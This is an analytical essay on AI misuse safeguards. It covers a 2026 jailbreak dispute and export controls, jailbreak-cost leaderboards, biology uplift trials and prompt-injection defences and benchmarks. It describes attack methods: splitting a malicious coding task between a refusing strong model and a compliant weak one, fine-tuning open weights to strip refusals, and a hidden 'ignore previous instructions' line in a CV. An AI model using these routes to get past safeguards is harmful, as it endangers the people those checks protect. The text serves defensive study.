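Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says the government telephoned at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned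 of Curbs on Top AI Models* (News Times, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg). The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Deployers also lost access to the model that evening. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for indirect uses, such as office software that called Fable in the background or switched automatically to the newest model.

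The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also said in three earlier advisory opinions that remote use of software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

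#### What the two sides disputed

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave an attacker nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, had read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had obtained the kind of help defenders need from any AI model, and she called the government's response "way out of line" with the report.

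Administration officials gave a more serious account, saying that the workaround opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem. A source familiar with the calls said that Anthropic had brushed off the first warnings. Anthropic's side denied this and said that it had never refused to fix anything. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* quoted David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, complaining that the company had put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

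Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* relays a Semafor report that the government also believed a China-linked group might already have used the same method. The report did not make clear what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said they had never raised the matter with the company.

In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He attributed such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

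Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the original safeguards and their replacement and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Only Anthropic has reported this judgement. If it is accurate, a worldwide ban is hard to explain, unless officials thought that even very strong safeguards were too weak for this model. One official did tell Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos.

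The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is relevant to how much harm this output could do, but it does not show that the safeguard worked. Fable had done something its classifiers were supposed to block, so officials had reason to wonder what else might get through. But Anthropic warned that if the whole industry had to withdraw models over narrow bypasses, new releases would essentially stop.

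#### The new classifier and the return of the model

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June he exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence rule for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who saw Lutnick's letter, reported that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to impose a licence requirement again.

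Anthropic had meanwhile trained another classifier for the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known method and does not measure how well the classifier would block unreported ones. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, but given how few users are attackers, even a small increase would affect far more programmers than attackers.

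By September Anthropic had changed part of the rule. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to help users find software vulnerabilities, but not develop exploits for them. Anthropic says its newest cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because of this change. In June, Amazon's researchers had mostly obtained help with finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic had apparently concluded that blocking such help hindered defenders more than attackers.

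#### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute would have been easier to settle if the two sides had used the same scale to score the finding. Anthropic proposed a scale on 30 June and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria, and we can roughly guess from public accounts how Amazon's finding would score.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
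|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do things that existing tools cannot | Low, if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many offensive tasks | Disputed: "narrow" to Anthropic, "full cyber abilities" to officials |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes little skill or effort | Unclear; one demonstration of an exploit, no known attack |
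| Discoverability | Others can easily find or obtain the technique | Possibly high; Amazon reported it two days after release |

Someone who cares most about capability gain would consider this finding minor, but someone worried about discoverability might want it fixed that night. The proposal does not yet include a way to combine the four scores. It commits Anthropic to starting preliminary fixes as soon as the company confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one attackers are already using against power grids or banks.

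A scale is useful only if findings reach the provider. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks, even though companies can usually fix the ones they hear about. The article appeared in August, after Anthropic announced a reporting programme for Fable 5 on 30 June. Amazon's report reached the White House within days, and Anthropic says the first official call about it included a deadline but no details.

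### Comparing one provider with another

Most of the figures so far come from the company that built the safeguard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026 by the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, compares models under the same conditions. FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into components and built a toolkit that recombined them automatically. They then ran several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats against four models.

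FAR.AI calls an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these domains. For each model, it estimated how much an attacker with the toolkit would have to spend to find one. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every domain tested, and $24 was enough for cyber alone. Finding a universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

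The gap is too wide for moderate errors in the estimates to close. It also fits Davies's view that resistance comes from engineering work, since all four models came from large companies and FAR.AI says every weakness it found has a defence already in use elsewhere.

The $14,000 figure is a lower bound that reflects how far the search went, and the real cost could be much higher. It could also be lower for an experienced attacker, because the headline estimates assume someone who puts in little effort. For some models, an experienced attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI tested a selection of attacks and kept some back, and it does not treat a good result as proof of security. The group is independent of the four companies, but it has tested earlier versions of Anthropic's classifiers, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge.

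FAR.AI's published results still cover only those four models, and newer ones have replaced several of them. The security company Gray Swan has more recent figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 54 models and measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds for chemical and biological misuse. In its November 2026 results for chemical weapons, attempts succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These percentages cannot be converted into FAR.AI's dollar figures, because the two groups used different attacks and different definitions of success.

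A 1.4% failure rate gives less protection against someone who tries repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 tries. Real attempts are not independent, and one success may give the attacker only a fragment of what he needs. But iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker found these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. The protection a low failure rate gives therefore depends on how many attempts the provider allows before it notices the pattern and closes the account.

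## The argument that misuse cannot be prevented inside the model

Refusal training and classifiers both depend on recognising a harmful request. In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a lot of misuse involves no such request. *AI safety is not a model property*, their essay featured by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024), compares building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer "that can't be used for bad things". They thought jailbreaks were potentially fixable, but were concerned about misuse that succeeds even when every safeguard in the model works as intended.

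### The argument in four steps

Their main example is phishing, emails that trick people into opening a harmful attachment or typing a password into a fake website. In their own small tests, language models used public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to particular people. Such an email might only remind someone of an urgent deadline and ask her to open a document, and an honest colleague could send the same words. The harm is in the attachment, which the criminal has no reason to show to the model.

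The argument runs like this:

1. Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts that are not in the request.
2. The model has no access to those facts, because the person asking decides what to include.
3. A model that cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one has to treat them alike, so it either helps some criminals or turns away many honest users.
4. Defences against misuse should therefore be mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output.

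The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email would be to stop it from writing emails. A request to explain a poem can look the same whether or not it is someone's homework. Even a model that refused to write anything false could summarise real news stories for a propagandist, who would then add the misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts on social media did about fifty times as much damage as false ones.

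They also list exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it is important to train models to refuse requests for them. They put memorised copyrighted text in the same category. At first they included sexual images of adults made without consent, until a reader pointed out that the model does not know whether the person consented. They then agreed that this case was an example of their argument, since the model could avoid such images only by refusing all nudes. They still thought it worthwhile for models to refuse all nudes, and many developers take this approach.

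The essay is about misuse, and it says its argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection. It also says there is some use in training models to refuse and in having experts attack them before release.

### What it costs to refuse everyone

The example of nude images shows that the third step describes a trade-off, which a developer can sometimes settle by refusing everyone. Suppose many people send the same request, and a share *q* of them mean harm. A rule that uses only the text must give them all the same answer. Let *H* be the average harm that a malicious sender does with the answer, beyond what he would have done without it, and let *B* be its average value to an honest sender. Refusing is the better policy when

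*qH* > (1 − *q*)*B*.

Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask a model for an ordinary business email is a phisher, the email lets him steal an extra £500, and it is worth £1 to an honest sender. Writing it does an expected 5p of harm per request and about £1 of good, so the model should write it. Now suppose only one in a million people who ask how to make a virus more dangerous is malicious, but answering him does an extra £1 billion of harm on average. The expected harm is £1,000 per request, so the model should refuse even if the answer is worth £100 to each honest researcher. I have invented these numbers, and nobody knows the harm from a rare catastrophe with any precision, but the examples show how a model that cannot judge intent can be right to answer one kind of request and refuse another.

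Narayanan and Kapoor used biology to show how absurd a blanket refusal would be. They wrote that a model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering to be certain of not assisting bioterrorists. Anthropic came close to that policy with Fable 5's original biology classifier. Biologists are presumably a small share of its customers, but the block burdened them enough that Anthropic relaxed it within about two months.

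Some malicious users reveal their intent in the request. If someone asks for an email that will trick his colleagues into giving up their passwords, the model can refuse based on the wording alone. But he can then ask for a polite reminder about passwords instead, so this kind of refusal mostly stops careless people.

### What the provider knows that the model does not

A provider that reviews accounts and checks identities has more information than the text of one request. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and call the ability to find malicious users afterwards a notable advantage of closed models. An analyst may be able to match an account's queries to an attack that has already happened, such as a disinformation campaign on social media. The threat of suspension or prosecution might also deter misuse.

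In 2024 they could find little public evidence of how well such monitoring worked. Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign it stopped in 2025 is better evidence than they had.

Providers run some safeguards outside the model's weights, such as account review and separate classifiers, so this is not an argument against provider safeguards in general.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) takes a more optimistic view of the same difficulty. Safety systems that try to consider context usually infer it from the conversation, where anyone can claim to be a virologist. The paper proposes checking users in ways that are harder to fake, such as by institutional affiliation or the identity checks banks use. Vetted access works this way. In the formula, it divides the people who send a request into groups with different values of *q*, so the provider can answer one group and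 refuse another.

Verifying customers' identities works best when the legitimate users form a small, recognisable group, as virologists do. It is much less effective against phishing, because nearly everyone has a legitimate reason to write emails, and the provider can't tell from a customer's name what he plans to attach.

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law in the newsletter *Jural Networks*, replied to the essay in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on several important points but thinks they got others wrong. He calls safety "sometimes" a model property because it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model itself, while other measures belong in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. In his view, finding the best place to intervene takes skill and careful thought, and blanket statements that rule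 out either approach are unhelpful.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions and O'Keefe agrees that some measures belong outside the model. They differ on where to look first for safeguards. O'Keefe is right that the exceptions matter, because they include some of the worst harms. But Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case on everyday fraud, where harmful and harmless requests look alike and refusing them all would turn away a great many legitimate users.

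### Who acts outside the model

Some defences outside the model are neither provider safeguards nor deployment controls. For phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which recipients or their email services use. For biological weapons, they stress that an attacker needs a laboratory, reagents and equipment, so the companies that sell these could check their buyers. Such defences work just as well if the attacker never used AI.

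Consider a criminal who writes his own phishing software on top of a hosted model:

| Party | What it has access to | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model's provider | The requests and the account's history | Refuse, review or close the account |
| Criminal, as deployer | Everything, including his purpose | Set controls, though he has no reason to |
| Recipient's email service | The link, the attachment and similar emails to other people | Block the email or warn the recipient |
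| Recipient's employer | Its own login records | Require a second proof of identity |
| Recipient's bank | The payment and the customer's usual habits | Delay or question the payment |

Deployment controls can prevent misuse only when the user and the deployer are different people. A criminal who deploys a model himself chooses the system prompt, filters and tools, and he will not set them up to block his own misuse. A shop that sells kettles, by contrast, can limit its assistant to questions about orders and products, so that a customer cannot use it to write phishing emails at the shop's expense. That protects the shop's budget and reputation, but it will hardly reduce phishing, because the customer can use another chatbot. Such limits matter more when the deployer offers something hard to get elsewhere, such as remote control of laboratory equipment.

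Defences outside the model impose burdens too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that because any video might now come from an AI model, everyone has to change how they judge what is real. They believe developers should share these burdens, but they found no legal way to require this.

They also want to change the purpose of red teaming, the practice of having experts attack a model before release. They see little point in testing whether a model can be misused, since it always can be. They would rather have testers give defenders early warning by building the most capable attack they can, such as one that researches a target, writes the phishing email, takes over the account and hides its tracks. They would put outsiders in charge, because a developer that built such an attack might have to admit that its model was useful to criminals and that it could not prevent this.

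### Testing the claims about biology

The essay's claims about biological weapons date from March 2024, so they concern much weaker models than today's. Narayanan and Kapoor said that information on creating pathogens was already on the internet. They said the hard parts were getting the materials, growing cells without killing them or getting infected, and spreading the weapon. They criticised an OpenAI study that measured only whether a model helped people find information.

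Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the laboratory part. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together represent how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help without those safeguards.

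| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed the cell culture task, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of a result at least as favourable to the models as the one observed if the models made no difference. Access to the models did not detectably help people complete all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models got further on average and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

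These results fit the claim that written information was not the main obstacle for novices. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample sterile. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents.

But the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Because the actual rates were much lower, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also provided the laboratory and the materials, so they did not test whether a model helps someone obtain them, which Narayanan and Kapoor had called the real question. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result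 as a worst case.

On computer-based biology tasks, models helped novices far more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance.

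Together, the studies suggest that in 2025 models gave novices a lot of knowledge but much less practical skill. This limit is less reassuring when the user is a trained biologist, who already has that skill. Newer models may also be more useful in the laboratory. The most recent models in the trial came out in August 2025, ten months before Anthropic decided that Fable 5 needed such a broad block on biology.

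### Marginal risk

In the formula above, *H* includes only the harm that a model adds. Narayanan and Kapoor call this marginal risk, meaning the extra risk from releasing a model compared with existing models and other technology, given existing defences. Earlier, with a larger group of researchers, they judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically and substantial for making sexual images of people without their consent.

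The judgement about software is probably more outdated. According to Anthropic, a model was doing most of the tactical work in a real espionage campaign by 2025. That model was closed, but open-weight models have improved too.

Developers now use the idea when they decide whether to publish a model's weights. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) introduced the company's first open-weight model, Beam, in November. The company compared Beam with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in a small trial without laboratory work. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding Beam would prevent little harm.

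The weakness of this reasoning is that the baseline changes with each release. If each new model adds 10% to the existing risk, every release looks minor, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was. A developer that wants to know how far the risk has risen also needs a fixed comparison, such as what people could do with the internet alone.

### Splitting a task among models

An attacker can also combine models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) observes that many malicious projects consist of a difficult but harmless part and an easy but malicious one. The attacker can give the difficult part to a strong model that refuses malicious requests, and the easy part to a weaker model that does not.

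In one experiment, researchers tried to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw, which an attacker might try to slip into software other people use. The strong model wrote a secure program without being told about the flaw, and the weak model then added the flaw. The researchers tried this on 300 pairings of a programming task with a flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model, never succeeded alone because it nearly always refused.

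| Weaker model | Success alone, by the better of two methods | Success with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

One of the two methods had the weaker model do both steps itself. Its poor results show that the improvement came from using a second model and not just from splitting the task. The improvement ranged from 39 percentage points for Llama 2 70B to four for Llama 2 13B. The researchers used GPT-4 instead of security experts to judge success, and Claude 3 Opus to generate the test questions, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

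For tasks that a person would find hard to divide, the researchers had the weak model invent related but harmless problems. The strong model solved these, and the weak model used the solutions as examples when attempting the original task.

Better refusal training would not have prevented any of this, because the strong model received only requests it was supposed to answer. The misuse would also be hard to detect through account review, because the provider has a record of only the harmless half of the work. All these models are now obsolete. A current open-weight model might be able to do both halves of such a task, in which case an attacker would not need to split the work.

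### Switching to a less protected model

An attacker whose request is refused can try another provider. FAR.AI estimated that some companies' models are far cheaper to jailbreak than others. If all of these models can do what the attacker wants, he will choose the one that is cheapest to jailbreak, and the other providers' stronger safeguards will not prevent the harm.

Open-weight models make switching easier still, because anyone with the weights can reverse the refusal training by training the model further on examples that make refusals less likely. The model still has the knowledge it gained from its original training text, so the new training only has to change when the model uses it. This generally takes much less data and computing than teaching the knowledge from scratch. Jones and colleagues noted in 2024 that fine-tuning could remove the refusal training of open models. The provider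 cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests in its tests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures describe the released model and don't show how it would respond if someone retrained it to comply with harmful requests.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can make a safeguard harder to undo by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by filtering out knowledge related to biological threats, then trying to restore it by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, about as much text as two or three thousand novels. Filtering did not reduce their general performance.

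*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that later work supports the approach. Undoing data filtering took orders of magnitude more computing than undoing safeguards added after the original training. Two groups also found that filtering reduced performance in the targeted field more in larger models than in smaller ones. But the largest model in those comparisons had about five billion weights, while Beam has about 501 billion.

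Developers of specialised biological models also filter their data. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and the training data for ESM3-open excludes many viral proteins. The results from language models may not apply to these models, which learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text.

Filtering has limits even when it works. A well-funded group could collect more data and train for longer than O'Brien and colleagues did. Someone could also put the missing information in the prompt, and a capable model may be able to use it. Filtering removes the knowledge for everyone, so an honest virologist who downloads the model can't get it from the model either, and there is no vetted version to apply for.

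Data filtering also works only for knowledge that developers can separate from the rest. Removing documents from the training data cannot stop a model from writing phishing emails without also stopping it from writing ordinary ones. *Position* (2026), which argues that limiting a model's capabilities should be a separate goal from alignment, lists knowledge with both good and bad uses among the unsolved problems, along with the risk that a model may combine harmless things it has learned into a harmful ability. The paper recommends combining data filtering with changes to the weights and checks on inputs, outputs and actions. However, anyone running an open-weight model can leave out the checks.

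### How far open-weight models lag behind

Safeguards on closed models achieve more when open-weight models are far behind. If open-weight models are a year away from being able to do some dangerous task, a provider whose closed model reliably refuses it can keep that ability from most people for about a year. That gives software companies time to fix vulnerabilities and laboratory suppliers time to improve their checks.

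The lag differs from task to task, so an average over many benchmarks is a poor guide to a particular danger. Reflection AI claims "frontier level reasoning" for Beam, but when it calls Beam's overall performance competitive, it is comparing Beam with larger models such as GLM-5.2, not with the best closed models. On some tasks there may be no lag. During the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic said that a model from Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models, had identified the same software vulnerabilities as Fable. If so, blocking Fable from finding them would not have kept them from attackers, and the software's owners still had to fix the code.

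## Prompt injection and the limits of training a model to resist it

In a prompt injection attack, the user is usually honest, and the planted instruction often asks for something the assistant routinely does, such as issuing a refund. Refusal training helps little because such a request is objectionable only because of who wrote it. The provider instead has to train the model to follow instructions from some people and ignore those from others, although all the instructions reach the model in the same form.

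### One stream of tokens

Software engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. Suppose the kettle shop's website has a box for an order number, and its software pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command that finds the order with that number. A visitor who types database code meaning "1, or any other number" gets every order in the shop. This attack is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language that most such databases use. The attacker supplies what should be data, and the database runs part of it as an instruction.

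Parameterised queries prevent this. The shop's software sends the command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and the database determines the command's structure before it handles that text, so the text can only be a value to look up, whatever it contains.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), technical director David C argues that language models do not separate data from instructions. A database stores data and carries out instructions in different operations, but a model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. In his example, recruitment software asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. Nothing in the model's design stops that line from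 acting as an instruction.

### Training a model to rank its sources

A provider can teach a model an order of priority like OpenAI's, often called an instruction hierarchy, by building training conversations in which a low-ranking text contradicts a high-ranking one and rewarding replies that follow the higher. Li and colleagues describe three more specific versions that researchers have developed for cases where the low-ranking text is outside data. One of them, StruQ, splits the input into separate slots for the user's query and the data, then fine-tunes the model to answer only the query.

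SecAlign trains on preferences between replies. For each input containing an injection, there is a good reply, which does what the user asked, and a bad one, which does what the attacker asked. If *P* is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and *P*₀ the probability before this training began, the method tries to increase

log [*P*(good) / *P*₀(good)] − log [*P*(bad) / *P*₀(bad)].

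Training makes the good reply more likely relative to the bad one, but it never makes the bad one impossible. Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, also adds a separate label for untrusted data to the input format of Meta's Llama models.

Training a model to resist prompt injection can also make it ignore instructions that the user wants it to follow. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks a model to complete the tasks in an email from Alice, which requests a short message based on a CV. Meta SecAlign replied that it could see no tasks in the email. A kettle shop's assistant would have the same trouble if a customer said "please do what I asked in my email" and the email asked for a new lid instead of a refund. The assistant has to follow that instruction and ignore a stranger's, even though both arrive through the mailbox.

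Li and colleagues' own method, ReasAlign, trains the model to work through this distinction before it answers. In one training example, the user asks how often a student magazine is published, and the accompanying passage has an unrelated question planted halfway through. The model learns to write out what the user wanted, note that the planted question conflicts with it, and return to the question about the magazine. Some of the planted instructions are harmless, so that the model doesn't learn to look only for wording that sounds malicious. At run time, the trained model generates several candidates for each reasoning step, and a second model picks the best.

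On CyberSecEval2, a test in which most of the outside data contains instructions the model should follow, ReasAlign completed 94.6% of the users' tasks, and 3.6% of the attacks against it succeeded. Meta SecAlign completed 56.4% of the tasks, and 74.4% of the attacks succeeded. A Llama model without either defence completed 78.2% of the tasks. GPT-4o-mini wrote ReasAlign's training examples and also graded the answers, which may have favoured ReasAlign.

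An attacker can look for wording that no fixed set of training examples covers, so OpenAI now generates new attacks during training. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI built to attack its other models and keeps internal. GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. It earns a reward when a defending model fails, while the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. If defenders were rewarded only for resisting, they could score well by ignoring all incoming text. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find different attacks.

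OpenAI says it used as much computing power for GPT-Red as for some of its largest training runs of this kind. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, trained against GPT-Red, failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on its hardest test of direct injection, in which the attacker writes to the model itself rather than through a web page or email. Abinaya (2026) reports in Cyber Security News that 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attempts now succeed against Sol.

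### The "inherently confusable deputy"

David C does not think training will fully prevent prompt injection. He suggests treating it as a case of the confused deputy, an older problem in computer security. The deputy is a program with more authority than the people who use it. Suppose a company's report-writing program is allowed to write to the billing file and saves reports wherever a user asks. A user with no access to the billing file can use the program's authority to overwrite it by naming it as the place to save his report.

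Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program save each report with the permissions of the person who asked for it. The attack then fails every time. The fix depends on the program keeping track of whose request it is carrying out. The shop's assistant is also a deputy, because it can issue refunds and a stranger who emails the shop cannot. But once the email is in the model's input, the model has no reliable record of which parts of its next output came from the stranger. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable". He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and to consider not using a language model where they can't accept the remaining risk.

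He says there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. Anthropic also called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" when it announced the improved resistance of Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, makes the stronger claim that we know prompt injection is impossible to prevent in the general case, though he adds that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. One of his readers objected that the research he linked to was about jailbreaks and did not prove this. The reader granted that it may always be possible to confuse models that process a single undifferentiated stream of tokens to some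 degree, but thought other architectures seemed possible.

The reader has a point, because David C's argument is about current models. A future design might mark every token with its source, in a way that no wording could forge, and restrict what tokens from outside can do. That could stop a stranger's email from passing as the shop's own instructions. But I doubt it would protect models as well as parameterised queries protect databases. A database never has to understand the text inserted into a query, while the assistant has to let the email influence its answer, or it will miss that the lid is cracked. Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would let through the false sentence "a manager has already approved this refund in full", because it isn't an instruction.

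### What the benchmark for Opus 5 measured

The most detailed public figures on how often prompt injections succeed despite training are in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the technical report Anthropic published with the model in July 2026. The figures come from the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers.

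The benchmark grew out of a public competition in which contestants tried to hijack an agent without its user noticing. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the competition in a paper whose authors include staff from both government institutes and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that at least one attack succeeded against each model.

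For the benchmark, participants attacked models in 28 new scenarios, trying to make the agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money. The benchmark contains 1,130 of their attacks, chosen because they transferred well between models. Anthropic tested its own models without their additional safeguards. It tested competitors' models through their public services, which may have included safeguards.

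| Model | Attacker succeeds in one attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

I calculated the last column myself. Among models not made by Anthropic, Meta's Muse Spark had the best result within 15 attempts, at 16.5%. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but the conditions don't seem to favour its models, since only they had to run without extra protection.

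GPT-5.5, the model before Sol, scored 20.8% within 15 attempts, so Sol's 20.0% is hardly an improvement. OpenAI's sixfold reduction comes from a test that measures something different. It is for direct injection, and GPT-Red's attacks are the kind that Sol trained against. The IPI attacks are indirect, and people devised them, so Sol's training may have helped little against them.

### Why fifteen attempts are less than fifteen times as dangerous

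If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 3.1% and *k* = 15, this gives about 38% for Sol, nearly twice the observed 20.0%. For Opus 5, with *p* = 0.2%, it gives 3.0%, against an observed 2.0%. The gap for Opus 5 is weaker evidence because the 0.2% is rounded, and if the true figure were 0.15%, independence would give 2.2%.

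The likely explanation is that successes cluster in a minority of cases. If attacks on Sol never work in 78% of cases, and each attempt works 14% of the time in the other 22%, then a single attempt succeeds about 3.1% of the time overall, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeds about 20% of the time, as in the benchmark. Other patterns would also fit those two numbers, so testing this one requires a third number.

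The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an older Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. When I fit the same two-group pattern to only the first two figures, it predicts 61% for a hundred attempts, close to the reported 63%.

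Anthropic's system card also has direct evidence that successful attacks cluster, from a test in which Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of them succeeded, or about 15 in 2,800. All 15 were in the same scenario. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%, high enough that an attacker with 15 tries would succeed at least once more than two-thirds of the time. If every attempt across the 14 scenarios had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would probably have succeeded in about nine of them.

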